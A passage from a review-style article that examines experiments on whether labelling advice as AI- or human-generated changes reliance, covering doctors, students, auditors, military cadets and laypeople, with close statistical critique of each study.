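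However, this comes from an exploratory analysis, and it doesn't fit well with the finding that the psychiatrists also agreed less with correct recommendations when these were labeled as coming from an AI. Agreement is the rating closest to an actual decision, but Maslej and colleagues didn't ask for treatment decisions, so they can't show whether the psychiatrists would have acted on that difference. It was also partly reasonable to prefer the human source, because the patient's own psychiatrist would know things about her that an AI would not.

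Gaube and colleagues also suggest that the ratings may not have reflected what doctors really thought, for example because doctors gave answers they considered socially acceptable. Doctors might hesitate to criticise Dr. Johnson but not software. Maslej and colleagues looked for signs of this by comparing trainees with established psychiatrists, assuming that trainees would be more reluctant to criticise a colleague. The label's effect did not differ significantly between the two groups, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a difference as large as the effect itself.

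### Doses and response times

A doctor's choice of dose is a finer measure of reliance than whether they agree with a diagnosis, since their confidence can change a lot before their answer does. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive-care doctors to choose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure for imaginary patients with sepsis. For each patient, the doctors saw either no advice, the doses that other doctors had prescribed, an AI's suggestion, or an AI's suggestion with an explanation.

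The average fluid dose differed from doses chosen without advice by 90 ml per hour when doctors saw the AI's suggestion and by 70 ml per hour when they saw their peers' doses. Only the AI's effect was significant. These are absolute differences, so chance variation alone would make them greater than zero.

Nagendran and colleagues conclude that the AI influenced doctors more than peers did. But their tests compare each source with no advice rather than with each other. The two sources also suggested different doses, so the doctors may have changed their prescriptions more after the AI's advice because it was further from what they would have prescribed.

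In the experiment, doctors who said the AI's explanations were useful did not follow the explained suggestions more closely than doctors who said the explanations were not. Doctors' attitudes to AI were also not significantly associated with how close their doses were to the AI's.

A label might also affect how carefully people check advice without changing what they decide. Van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues (2025) tested this with laypeople in *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*. In their second experiment, 46 people agreed or disagreed with advice about whether X-rays showed a broken bone. They read that the advice came from an AI in one half of the experiment and from trained radiologists in the other.

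Participants took 47 milliseconds longer to respond to the AI's advice than to the radiologists'. Agreement differed noticeably only when the bone was intact and the advice was correct (88% for the AI and 92% for the radiologists). Van Maanen and colleagues fitted a model in which people gather evidence until they have enough to decide, and concluded that people require more evidence before responding to an AI. The delay is fairly clear, but this experiment doesn't clearly support that explanation, because the estimated probability that people required more evidence for the AI ranged from 31% to 83%, depending on whether the advice was correct and whether they agreed with it.

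Laypeople who can't read X-rays well have more reason than radiologists to depend on a label, so the result may not carry over to doctors. A field experiment may soon provide better evidence about doctors' behaviour. *Physician Responses to Patient Use of Generative AI for Self-Diagnosis* (Burtch, 2026), a registry entry from January, describes a plan to study between 288 and 960 physicians in online consultations. AI-simulated patients will mention a possible diagnosis from an AI, mention one from a friend of a friend, or mention none. The researchers will measure the physicians' diagnoses, recommended treatments and response times. The entry contains no results, and because the human source is not a colleague, the experiment won't show whether doctors rely more on an AI or on another doctor.

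## Students advised by ChatGPT or by an "expert"

In April 2023, Zhang credited a language model's answers to an "expert", the reverse of the study by Gaube and colleagues, which credited human experts' advice to an AI. The participants were 118 undergraduates at the University of California, Berkeley, most of them studying business. They answered 2,828 multiple-choice questions in 25 subjects, from physics to American history, taken from a collection of real tests that researchers use to evaluate language models.

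The advice was GPT-3.5's answer to the same question, which was right 64% of the time. The students' own first choices were right only 42% of the time, so the advice could help them a lot. Zhang randomly chose which label each student saw, and whether they saw the model's written justification or only its answer. After every question, students learned the correct answer and how many points they had earned. They had to answer at least 20 questions.

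### Paying for accurate probabilities

Students divided 100% among the four possible answers, once before and once after the advice. To score each set of probabilities, Zhang took the difference between each probability and the truth (1 for the correct answer, 0 for the others), squared the four differences and added the squares. Students earned 750 points minus 1,000 times that sum.

A student who put 25% on each of the four answers earned no points. A student who put 100% on one answer earned 750 points if it was right and lost 1,250 if it was wrong. A student who put 70% on one answer and 10% on each of the others earned 630 points if the 70% answer was right and lost 570 if it was wrong. Under this rule, students can expect the most points if they report what they actually believe, which matters because Zhang calculated weight on advice from the probabilities they reported.

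The prizes weakened this incentive somewhat. The top five scorers won $10 each, and students with more points had a better chance of winning $50 in a draw. Zhang acknowledges that rewarding the top scorers may have encouraged overconfidence, since a student who wants to finish near the top may do better by taking risks.

### The effect of the "expert" label

Before collecting the data, Zhang predicted that students would give more weight to advice from the chatbot. The average weights, calculated from the main regression, point slightly in that direction:

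| | Answer only | Answer with justification |
|---|---|---|
| "AI chatbot" | 0.33 (24 students) | 0.39 (32 students) |
| "Expert" | 0.30 (28 students) | 0.33 (34 students) |

Neither the label nor the justification had a significant effect. For students who saw only answers, the difference between the expert and the chatbot was −0.027, with a 95% interval of about −0.14 to +0.09. The expert's weight could therefore plausibly be anywhere from 0.19 to 0.42.

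For students who saw justifications, the difference was −0.054, with an interval of roughly −0.16 to +0.05. Combining the two groups gives a difference of about −0.04 and a narrower interval of about −0.12 to +0.03. A large advantage for the expert is therefore unlikely, at least for students like these, but the chatbot could still have had an advantage as large as about 0.12.

Zhang estimates that detecting a difference of the observed size would take 412 students, a sample about four times larger than the experiment's. But by the usual formula, 412 is the number needed for each label, so the experiment would need about 820 students in total, or seven times as many as it had.

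Students probably noticed the label, because it appeared again with the result of every question. But the label was vague, because Zhang did not say what the expert was an expert in. One student wrote afterwards that they had imagined a different professor answering each question. Others may have pictured one person answering questions on everything from nutrition to formal logic, and expected less of that person.

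### What did change reliance

Students gave advice 0.061 more weight on topics they felt uncomfortable with than on topics they felt comfortable with (95% interval 0.02 to 0.10). This was sensible, since their own first answers were right 38% of the time on uncomfortable topics and 46% on comfortable ones. The 0.061 estimate is much more precise than the estimate of the label's effect because the same students answered questions on both kinds of topic.

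Zhang planned the analyses of the label and of topic familiarity in advance. The other findings come from exploratory analyses, which are more likely to turn up chance patterns.

Zhang scored students from 0 to 4 on whether they had heard of chatbots, used one, used one for a class, and used one to answer multiple-choice questions. When advice was labeled as coming from a chatbot, each extra point was associated with 0.050 more weight on the advice, which was only marginally significant. When it was labeled as coming from an expert, each extra point was associated with 0.017 more weight.

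Zhang takes this as a sign that students who knew what chatbots could do trusted the "chatbot" more. But the difference between the two labels could easily be due to chance, and people who use chatbots may be more open to advice in general. Most of the effect seemed to come from whether students had ever used a chatbot, and only about 17% of the answers came from students who never had.

The accuracy of earlier advice had a clearer effect. Zhang did not ask students how accurate they thought the adviser was, but estimated it from the advice they had seen:

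estimated accuracy = (0.5 + number of correct answers so far) / (1 + number of answers so far)

After five questions, the estimate is 0.58 if the adviser has been right three times and 0.75 if it has been right four times. In the regression, that extra correct answer raises the weight on the next piece of advice by about 0.10 under the chatbot label and 0.08 under the expert label. Both figures are larger than the estimated effect of the label. This is better causal evidence than the result for past use, because students received random questions, so whether they saw good advice early on was largely luck.

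Students also seemed to react more strongly to the chatbot's most recent answer than to the expert's. After a correct answer, they gave the chatbot's next piece of advice about 0.08 more weight, compared with about 0.04 for the expert's. The difference between the labels was not significant at the 5% level, though it would fit the idea that people judge machines more harshly for mistakes.

Students gave the advice too little weight under both labels. Zhang calculated that they would have scored best by moving 61% of the way towards it on every question, far more than the average in any of the four groups. They ignored it about 40% of the time. After seeing the advice, they favoured the right answer 57% of the time, and they would have done better by copying the model. Even when they gave the advised answer less than a 10% chance, it was right 42% of the time.

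Low reliance on average doesn't rule out over-reliance on particular answers. The written justifications seem to have helped students tell good advice from bad, because only students who saw them gave noticeably more weight to correct answers than to wrong ones. But none of Zhang's regressions tests whether the expert label made students more likely to follow the model's mistakes.

### How feedback can wash out a label

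A label matters most when people have little else to judge an adviser by. As they get feedback, what Önkal and colleagues call experienced credibility gradually replaces presumed credibility. In Zhang's experiment, students' experience of the adviser was the same under both labels.

Suppose a student expects advice to be right 80% of the time if it comes from an expert and 60% if it comes from a chatbot, and gives either expectation as much weight as the experience of five questions. If the advice is then right 64% of the time, the expectations move to 72% for the expert and 62% for the chatbot after five questions, and to 67% and 63% after 20. Over 24 questions, about the average number Zhang's students answered, the gap averages 8 points, compared with 20 at the start. An analysis of all the answers together could therefore miss a label effect that was initially substantial.

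It isn't clear that this happened, because Zhang does not report the label's effect on the first few questions. In an exploratory analysis of students who saw no justifications, the chatbot's advantage over the expert was instead 0.14 larger on the optional questions after the twentieth. Zhang suggests that the students who continued were more engaged. But only 26 students answered at least 25 questions, and the label and the feedback may have influenced who continued, so the remaining students under the two labels may no longer be comparable.

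*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports stronger evidence that people need feedback to learn from an adviser's record. In one experiment, 203 students each discussed five questions with OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The model argued for the wrong answer on the last question, which the student had answered correctly and with confidence.

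When students learned the correct answer after each conversation, 67% of them gave up a correct answer after talking with the model if it had been right on the first four questions, compared with 21% if it had been wrong on all four. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could have been due to chance. The experiment did not compare source labels, but it suggests that people who never find out whether advice was right may keep judging it by their first impression of the adviser.

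### Detecting machine-written news

Fu and Hanaki (2024), in *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*, asked students at Osaka University in Japan to read 30 news articles and estimate what percentage of each a human had written. Ten articles were written entirely by humans, ten entirely by GPT-2, an early language model, and ten started with human text and ended with GPT-2's. For each article, students gave an estimate, saw advice and estimated again, but they received no feedback until the end of the experiment. They earned up to 2,300 yen, depending on the accuracy of one randomly chosen estimate.

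Fu and Hanaki first compared advice from ChatGPT (GPT-4) with advice from another student in the same session. In 2025, they repeated the ChatGPT condition and added advice from students in earlier sessions and from academics in linguistics. The table shows the results from the February 2026 version of the paper.

| Source of advice | Year | Students | Weight on advice | Average error of the advice |
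|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 2023–24 | 45 | 0.59 | 28 points |
| Student in the same session | 2023–24 | 42 | 0.33 | 28 points |
| ChatGPT | 2025 | 42 | 0.51 | 28 points |
| Student from an earlier session | 2025 | 47 | 0.32 | 28 points |
| Linguistic expert | 2025 | 44 | 0.55 | 31 points |

The labels were true and each source gave its own advice, so the label may not explain all the differences. But the first gap between ChatGPT and students was large, at 0.27 (95% interval about 0.18 to 0.35), and the two sources' advice was almost equally accurate on average, so the students probably expected more of ChatGPT than of each other.

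Fu and Hanaki conclude that ChatGPT improved students' estimates mainly because its advice was better. But on average, its advice was only 0.2 percentage points better than the students' advice. Students may also have gained more from ChatGPT because they used its advice more, and averaging two similarly accurate estimates tends to cancel out some of the error.

The comparison between the linguists and ChatGPT is much less certain. Fu and Hanaki conclude from the 2025 sessions that students relied most on the linguists, whose lead was 0.05 and statistically significant. But the test seems to have treated each student's 30 answers as if they came from different people. A rough calculation from a regression that accounts for this gives an interval of −0.05 to +0.15 for the lead, so the students may have relied equally on the two or somewhat more on ChatGPT. If they did favour the linguists,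 it did not help them, because the linguists' advice was slightly less accurate. Unlike the students, the linguists were not paid for accuracy.

Students used ChatGPT an average of 1.2 days a week in 2023, 2.1 in 2024 and 3.0 in 2025, but the weight they gave its advice rose in 2024 and then fell. Students who used it more often also did not rely more on its advice. This need not contradict Zhang's result, since having used a chatbot at all may matter more than how often someone uses it.

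Students' expectations were a better predictor of how much weight they gave the advice. Fu and Hanaki asked the 2025 students whether AI or humans would be more accurate. They asked before the task, so using the advice could not have shaped the answers. Among students who then received ChatGPT's advice, those who had chosen AI gave it about 0.22 more weight than those who had not.

### Newer models

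Both experiments show how students responded to the chatbots of their time. When Zhang ran his experiment, ChatGPT had been public for less than five months, and the model that generated the advice got more than a third of the questions wrong. Students now have more experience with chatbots and more reason to expect correct answers, so the same labels might have a different effect.

Recent experiments with newer models fill only part of this gap. Kapadia and colleagues put different labels on text from GPT-5.3 Instant, but measured only ratings and intended reliance. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports an experiment with money at stake, in which people chose how much to donate. Donations did not differ between people advised by a language model, people advised by a human and people given no advice. But if neither adviser influenced the decision, we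 can't learn much from the experiment about which one people would follow when advice does influence them.

Jones and colleagues also compared GPT-5 with human advisers in an experiment with 263 American adults who received feedback, and called both "an advisor". The adviser always disagreed with the participant on the final question. GPT-5 persuaded 90% of participants if it had been right on all four earlier questions and 55% if it had been right on two. Human advisers persuaded 51% and 45%, a difference that could have been due to chance. A good record helped the model more, but the model also wrote messages about four times as long as the humans' and probably argued better.

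Almost everyone who talked to GPT-5 recognised it as an AI, but 53% of those who talked to a human also thought they were talking to an AI. This allows a rough comparison between people who believed their human adviser was an AI and those who didn't. Human advisers persuaded 51% of one group and 47% of the other, a difference that was not significant. However, participants formed these beliefs themselves, so something in the conversation could have affected both their beliefs and whether they were persuaded.

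## Civil servants, auditors and security judgments

Civil servants, auditors and soldiers make decisions that affect other people, and they may have to justify them afterwards. In experiments on such decisions, calling an adviser an AI made little difference to judgments about teachers and aircraft, but auditors relied less on an AI than on human specialists in at least one situation.

### Predictions about teachers

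Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) showed people in the Netherlands a prediction of how well a teacher would perform and evidence that contradicted it. Some participants read that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. The researchers tested for *automation bias*, or over-reliance on machines, and found no evidence of it in this experiment or in a second one.

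The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background to test for *selective adherence*, or following advice mainly when it fits one's stereotypes. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. This tendency did not differ significantly between the algorithm's advice and the expert's.

Selective adherence can make decisions unfair even if the advice is fair. Suppose an algorithm correctly flags 20 out of every 100 teachers as weak, whatever their background. If a school acts on 80% of the warnings about minority teachers and 50% of the warnings about other teachers, it will dismiss 16 out of every 100 minority teachers and 10 out of every 100 others. Replacing the algorithm with a human expert would not help if people were equally selective with both, but it would take a lot of data to establish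 that people are equally selective.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc then repeated the experiment with Dutch civil servants. They again found no automation bias, but this time no selective adherence either. They suggest that the civil servants were more alert to discrimination because of a recent scandal over childcare benefits, in which Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm.

People may also favour advice that fits their beliefs for reasons other than prejudice. In *'Just like I thought'*, an experiment with a mock predictive-policing system, Dutch police officers trusted and followed an AI's recommendations when these matched their professional intuition. As with the bank customers, some officers might have made the same choice without the AI's advice.

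### Friendly or enemy aircraft

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal version 2024), Horowitz and Kahn surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. In most rounds they then saw a recommendation from "a human analyst" or "an AI algorithm" and could change their answer.

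The wording was identical apart from the source. Half of the recommendations came from an adviser that "has undergone extensive testing and training to identify airplanes under these conditions". The rest came from one that was still being tested and trained. Each person saw several combinations over ten rounds, so the researchers could compare the same person's responses to different labels. They also chose at random whether the advice was right, so it was wrong about half the time.

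Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. This activation rate includes rounds in which the adviser had agreed with them.

Horowitz and Kahn report that people switched most often for the well-tested human analyst, but more often for the less-tested AI than for the less-tested human. They suggest that people might prefer even a half-trained AI to a half-trained human. If so, being well tested should have raised switching more for the human than for the AI. In the regressions, however, it raised switching by 1.6 percentage points for the human and 1.7 for the AI, each with a standard error of 0.4, so any reversal of preference between well-tested and less-tested advisers is probably very small.

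Another regression is not good evidence that people relied more on the AI. It shows a switching rate 4.5 percentage points higher for the AI, but it compares the AI rounds with all the others, including about 10,000 rounds in which participants got no advice and could not switch. Including those rounds would have produced a gap of about 4.6 points even if people had switched equally often for both advisers.

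The paper's main finding is that the predicted chance of switching after an AI's advice first rose and then fell with people's background in AI, a combined measure of knowledge, familiarity and experience. The chance was 20% for people with the least background, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this to beginners' overconfidence in a technology they know only a little about. They did not report the equivalent curve for the human analyst's advice, though, so the pattern may partly reflect how open people are to advice in general.

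### Military cadets and the public

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. This is a rare comparison of lay participants with people training for the profession, although the cadets were not yet officers.

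| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Changed answer after AI advice | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| Changed answer after human advice | 6.1% | 11.1% |
| Changed answer, well-tested adviser | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed answer, less-tested adviser | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Correct in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |

The source made no significant difference in either group. A rough calculation puts the 95% interval for the AI's lead in switching at about −1.7 to +2.5 percentage points among cadets and −0.6 to +2.6 among the public. These intervals are narrow, but the paper's summary tables report overall switching of 14% for cadets and 23% for the public, about twice the rates given here. If the tables are right, the differences between the sources could also be about twice as large.

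Cadets paid more attention than the public to whether the adviser was well tested, which is a better reason to follow advice than whether it came from a machine. They were also less likely to accept wrong advice from the AI. In the easier rounds, their predicted chance of accepting it was 8.3% (95% interval 4.4% to 12.1%), compared with 18.2% (15.0% to 21.3%) for the public, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

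Kahn and colleagues think military training may explain the difference, but say they can't prove it. The public did barely better during practice than guessing between two options, so many of them may not have understood the task or made much effort. Adjusting for practice scores may not fully correct for this. The public also took part in 2022, before ChatGPT made AI advice familiar, while the cadets took part in 2025. Because this analysis covers only the AI's advice, it doesn't show whether cadets are better at resisting mistaken advice from any source or only from a machine.

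Both groups rejected correct AI advice about equally often. Kahn and colleagues call such rejection algorithm aversion, but it doesn't show that people treat a machine worse than a human, because they might ignore a correct analyst just as readily.

### Auditors and a bank's bad loans

Auditors, who check whether companies' accounts are reliable, showed the clearest difference in how people respond to AI and human sources. *Man Versus Machine* (Commerford, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) found that auditors proposed smaller corrections to a client's accounts when their firm's contradictory evidence came from an AI instead of a human specialist. An earlier version of the paper, *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*, describes the experiment in detail.

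The participants were 170 senior auditors at the four largest accounting firms, who averaged about four years' experience. They imagined auditing a bank that had set aside money for loans it didn't expect customers to repay. If a bank sets aside too little, its profits look too high. The bank and the audit firm disagreed about the value of the property that secured the loans, and the audit firm's evidence implied that the bank had overstated its earnings by $28 million. The bank didn't want to change its figures.

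Some auditors read that the evidence came from their firm's internal valuation specialists, and others that it came from "Amadeus", the firm's own AI system. The evidence and the method behind it were the same for both groups. Both also read that their firm considered the source's predictions "reasonably accurate" and had approved the source for audit evidence. But the specialists were described as having degrees, certificates and experience with many clients, while Amadeus was described as the work of AI experts who had received input from such specialists.

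The researchers also varied how the bank had reached its own estimate. In one version, its staff had mostly used their judgment to update property values. In the other, the bank had systematically applied detailed market data. The second method looks more objective, but the bank had still left out the least favourable of three price indices, so its estimate could have been just as biased.

Auditors then proposed a correction. An auditor who fully accepted the firm's evidence would propose about $28 million, and one who accepted the bank's position would propose nothing, so a smaller correction means the auditor gave the firm's evidence less weight. This measure is similar to weight on advice, but it starts from the bank's figure instead of the auditor's own first answer.

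| Average proposed correction ($ million) | Bank used staff judgment | Bank used market data |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence from human specialists | 22.1 | 19.8 |
| Evidence from AI system | 19.9 | 11.2 |
| Difference (95% interval) | 2.2 (−2.1 to 6.4) | 8.6 (4.0 to 13.2) |

When the bank had used market data, auditors moved about 71% of the way to the firm's position if the evidence came from specialists, but only 40% if it came from the AI. When the bank had used staff judgment, the difference was much smaller and could have been due to chance, although the interval around the estimate includes a difference of more than $6 million.

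It is also uncertain whether the bank's method changed the effect of the label. The reported p-value is 0.02, but it comes from a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. An ordinary two-tailed test would give about 0.05. The result also depends on excluding 29 auditors who misidentified either the source of the evidence or the bank's method. With everyone included, the one-tailed p-value was 0.16.

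These exclusions removed 21 of the 101 auditors who had read about the AI but only 8 of the 98 who had read about the specialists, so the remaining groups may no longer be comparable. The $8.6 million difference is probably too large for this imbalance to explain all of it, but its exact size is uncertain.

### Doubts about the AI's expertise

The researchers argue that auditors gave the AI's evidence less weight because it came from a machine, not because they thought it was less expert. Auditors in both groups agreed that their firm saw the source as credible, with average ratings of 5.9 out of 7 for the specialists and 5.6 for the AI. But auditors who read about the AI were significantly more worried about its knowledge and expertise.

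The researchers adjusted for these worries and for how objective auditors thought the source was. The source still had a significant effect, but it explained about two-thirds less of the variation in corrections. Expertise may therefore explain a good part of the difference, as Hou and Jung would expect. But as in Hou and Jung's experiments, participants gave the ratings after making their decisions, which may have influenced the ratings.

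According to Gies College of Business (2025), a later study by Commerford and Ulla found that how much people relied on an AI depended on how a firm described the AI's ability to adapt.

Auditors rated the bank's evidence higher when the bank had used market data, whichever source their own firm had used. But higher ratings went with smaller corrections mainly when the firm's evidence came from the AI. The AI label may have made auditors readier to give in when they already rated the bank's evidence highly, though it apparently didn't raise the ratings themselves.

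### Could accountability explain the difference?

Auditors may have to explain to the client, their own managers and a regulator why a correction is needed. It could be easier to say "our valuation specialists disagree with you" than "our AI system disagrees with you", even if the evidence is the same. Specialists can also come to a meeting and answer questions. So an auditor could rely less on the AI even if they think its evidence is just as good.

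None of these experiments tested this explanation directly, but the auditor study came closest. Auditors rated how likely it was that the bank's management could be convinced to change an estimate mainly because of the source's evidence. Their ratings were higher when the source was the human specialists (p = 0.01), which fits the idea that a human is easier to cite.

Adjusting for these answers did not change the study's conclusions. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because convincing a client is only one part of accountability. An auditor might expect the client to resist either way and still prefer a human specialist to cite if a regulator asked questions. The firm had also approved both sources, which probably made the AI easier to defend than a new system would be in practice.

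Accountability could also have the opposite effect. *Computer Says No* (2021) notes that people who feel accountable examine decisions more thoroughly and use more information, which makes them less prone to automation bias. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) also cites evidence that social accountability reduces this bias. Auditors who expect a challenge might study the evidence more closely and so pay less attention to who produced it.

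This fits a different explanation of the auditors' behaviour. Commerford and Holman (2022), in *Evidence Specificity and Auditors' Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists*, suggest that auditors use the source as a mental shortcut, particularly when they aren't thinking hard about the evidence. If so, telling auditors they will have to justify their decision should shrink the gap between the AI and the specialists. If auditors instead prefer specialists because specialists are easier to cite, the same warning should widen the gap. An experiment could test this by warning a random half of the auditors under each label.

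## Laypeople judging medical advice

Unlike auditors and radiologists, patients can rarely check the advice they get. Most studies of how laypeople respond to labels on medical advice have participants read an answer to someone else's health question. This limits the results, because participants lose nothing by trusting or distrusting advice meant for a stranger.

### The same advice from a doctor, an AI or both

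Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, ran two experiments with 2,280 people in total. Participants read four short exchanges from a digital health platform, in which patients received replies to questions about giving up smoking, a colonoscopy, agoraphobia and reflux disease. Everyone read the same replies, but a third of participants read that a physician had written them, a third that an AI had, and a third that the two had worked together.

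ChatGPT drafted the replies, and a physician then edited, extended and checked them. The joint label was therefore accurate, while each of the other labels left out either ChatGPT or the physician.

The first experiment had 1,050 participants of about 60 nationalities. The table shows how much higher they rated the replies under the physician label, in standard deviations, with 95% intervals.

| Physician label compared with | Reliability | Empathy |
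|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.28 (0.13 to 0.43) | 0.27 (0.12 to 0.42) |
| Physician with AI | 0.29 (0.15 to 0.44) | 0.26 (0.11 to 0.41) |

These differences are small. A random person from the physician group would rate the replies as more reliable than a random person from the AI group about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the label had no effect. The label did not affect how easy people found the replies to understand, so seeing "AI" did not lower all of their ratings.

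In the second experiment, 1,230 British adults again rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic under both labels that mentioned AI, by at least 0.21 standard deviations. This experiment also measured how much they intended to rely on the advice, which was at least 0.31 standard deviations lower under both AI labels. The researchers excluded 137 people who misidentified the source at the end, but this probably doesn't explain the result, since the first experiment found much the same without such a rule.

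Participants in both experiments had to imagine being the patients who had asked the questions. Reis and colleagues suggest that people may resist medical AI because they fear it will overlook what is unique about them. If so, the label could matter more to people asking about their own health. But it could matter less to someone in pain who has no doctor to ask.

### Willingness and behavior

At the end of the second experiment, participants could save a link to the platform that had supposedly produced the replies. The platform did not exist, but the offer let the researchers observe behavior as well as ratings. Of those who had read the physician label, 19.3% saved the link, compared with 18.5% for the AI label and 22.9% for the joint label. Neither the AI label nor the joint label differed significantly from the physician label.

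The share of people who saved the link differed little between the two labels, with a rough 95% interval running from 6 percentage points lower under the AI label than under the physician label to 5 points higher. If the AI label had reduced readiness to save the link by 0.31 standard deviations, as it did willingness to follow the advice, the share would have fallen by 7 points, to about 12%. That drop is just outside the interval, so the null result is fairly informative.

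Saving a link is not the same as following advice. Someone who doubts a medical chatbot may still be curious to try one, and that curiosity could have offset a real reluctance. People who rated the replies more highly were also more likely to save the link, but the result shows at most that the AI label did not put people off looking at the tool.

### Doctors who use AI

In a study by Yang and colleagues, bank customers followed advice from a banker working with an AI more than advice from an AI alone. In the experiments by Reis and colleagues, adding a physician to the AI did not detectably change ratings of reliability or empathy. The banker had the final say over the advice, whereas the joint label in the second medical experiment described a chatbot whose replies a doctor had revised and supplemented. People may care more about who is in charge than whether a human took part. Reis and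 colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people trusted a combination of human and AI more when assured that humans would keep making the decisions.

Mentioning AI can also affect what people think of the doctor. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 adults rated a physician whose description either said they used AI for administration, diagnosis or treatment, or didn't mention AI.

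| Average rating (points) | No AI mentioned | Administrative AI | Diagnostic AI | Therapeutic AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | 3.85 | 3.71 | 3.66 | 3.58 |
| Trustworthiness | 3.88 | 3.66 | 3.62 | 3.61 |
| Empathy | 4.00 | 3.80 | 3.82 | 3.72 |
| Willingness to make an appointment | 3.61 | 3.32 | 3.16 | 3.15 |

Every kind of AI use significantly lowered every rating, and the three kinds did not differ significantly. By a rough calculation from the published intervals, trustworthiness fell by about 0.3 standard deviations and willingness to make an appointment by 0.3 to 0.4. The appointment question asked people about their own choice of doctor, but nobody booked an appointment.

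The most surprising result is that people were less willing to see a doctor who used AI for administrative work. Doubts about an AI's medical judgment can't easily explain this, because administrative software doesn't diagnose anyone. Perhaps people took any use of AI as a sign of a less personal practice, which would fit the lower ratings of empathy.

### Answers that an AI wrote

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of labels on answers that came entirely from a language model. A journal version appeared in 2025 as *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*. The researchers collected 150 questions and doctors' answers from HealthTap, an online health service, and had GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, answer the same questions. Four physicians then judged whether the model's answers were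 accurate.

The experiments used 30 of the doctors' answers, 30 model answers that the physicians had rated as highly accurate, and 30 that they had rated as less accurate. Each participant judged the answers to ten questions, one answer per question, while imagining that they had asked their own doctor, although the symptoms were someone else's.

In the first experiment, 98 people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer and were right about half the time, no better than chance. In the second, 96 people rated the answers without being told the source. On a five-point scale, their average trust was 4.26 for the model's accurate answers, 4.06 for its less accurate ones and 3.85 for the doctors' answers. Only the difference between the model's accurate answers and the doctors' answers was statistically significant. The doctors' answers were also harder to understand, and at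 least one contained several spelling mistakes, so presentation may partly explain their lower ratings.

The third experiment added labels. Each of 100 participants read that all the answers came from a doctor, an AI, or a doctor assisted by AI.

| Average trust (five-point scale) | "Doctor" | "AI" | "Doctor assisted by AI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' answers | 4.15 | 3.87 | 3.75 |
| Model's accurate answers | 4.55 | 4.10 | 4.10 |

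Crediting the model's accurate answers to a doctor raised trust by 0.45 points compared with correctly labelling them as AI. The difference is sizeable, but each label had only about 33 readers, and a rough interval runs from 0.1 to 0.8. For the doctors' own answers, the difference between the "doctor" and "AI" labels was smaller and could have been due to chance. As with the replies tested by Reis and colleagues, answers credited to a doctor assisted by AI were rated no higher than answers credited to AI alone.

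The labels had no significant effect on trust in the model's less accurate answers (p = 0.49). Shekar and colleagues conclude that trust rises only when an answer is both accurate and credited to a doctor. But with so few people per label, the experiment could easily have missed an increase of 0.3 points for the less accurate answers, so it doesn't rule out that a false label makes people trust bad answers more.

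The explanation also works only if people notice which answers are accurate. Participants who saw no labels trusted the accurate answers only 0.20 points more than the less accurate ones, a difference that could have been due to chance. If people can hardly tell the two apart, it is unclear why crediting a doctor would raise trust in only one of them.

The effect on trust is somewhat uncertain. The researchers asked eight questions about each of three sets of answers, which makes 24 tests of the labels, and about one of those would be significant by chance. They report two significant effects, both on trust. The labels did not significantly affect whether people said they would follow the advice.

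### Physicians who knew the source

The four physicians who rated the model's answers knew that an AI had written them. Shekar and colleagues wondered whether this had influenced the ratings, so they asked three of them to rate the doctors' answers too, and again told them the source. Six other physicians rated both kinds of answer without being told who had written them.

The physicians who did not know the source rated the two kinds of answer similarly for accuracy and completeness. Those who knew it rated the AI's answers significantly lower on both. This suggests that doctors, like laypeople, think less of medical advice when they know it comes from an AI. However, only three physicians knew the source, and the statistical tests treated the 150 answers, not the physicians, as the sample. One or two physicians who were unusually hard on AI, or unusually generous to colleagues, could have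 produced the difference.

If knowing the source did make those physicians harsher, that is a problem for the paper's main claim, because ratings made with that knowledge also determined which of the model's answers counted as less accurate. Some of those answers may have been good. The less accurate group was also broad. A physician could rate an answer "maybe" when its information was debatable or depended heavily on the patient's situation, and three ratings of "maybe" and one of "yes" were enough to put an answer in that group.

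The "less accurate" answers that people trusted were therefore not necessarily false. The experiment shows that laypeople didn't share the physicians' reservations, but they probably accepted dangerous advice less often than the results suggest.

### Separating the author from the label

People may trust an AI's answer more if it is credited to a doctor, and also because of how it is written. Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025) varied the author and the label separately to compare the two effects. They took answers to 75 health questions from a collection written by certified professionals and had GPT-4 write answers of similar length. They then labeled each answer as coming from "human professionals" or "artificial intelligence", regardless of who wrote it.

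Participants read answers to general questions such as "What are the symptoms of burns?" and rated them on 13 statements. The researchers averaged these ratings into a trust score from 1 to 5. No question concerned a particular patient, and participants made no decisions.

The researchers ran an online survey with 142 people and a laboratory study with 40. Each survey participant read answers by only one of the two authors but saw both labels. Laboratory participants read every combination of author and label.

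| Average trust score | Survey | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Model's text, human label | 4.07 | 3.92 |
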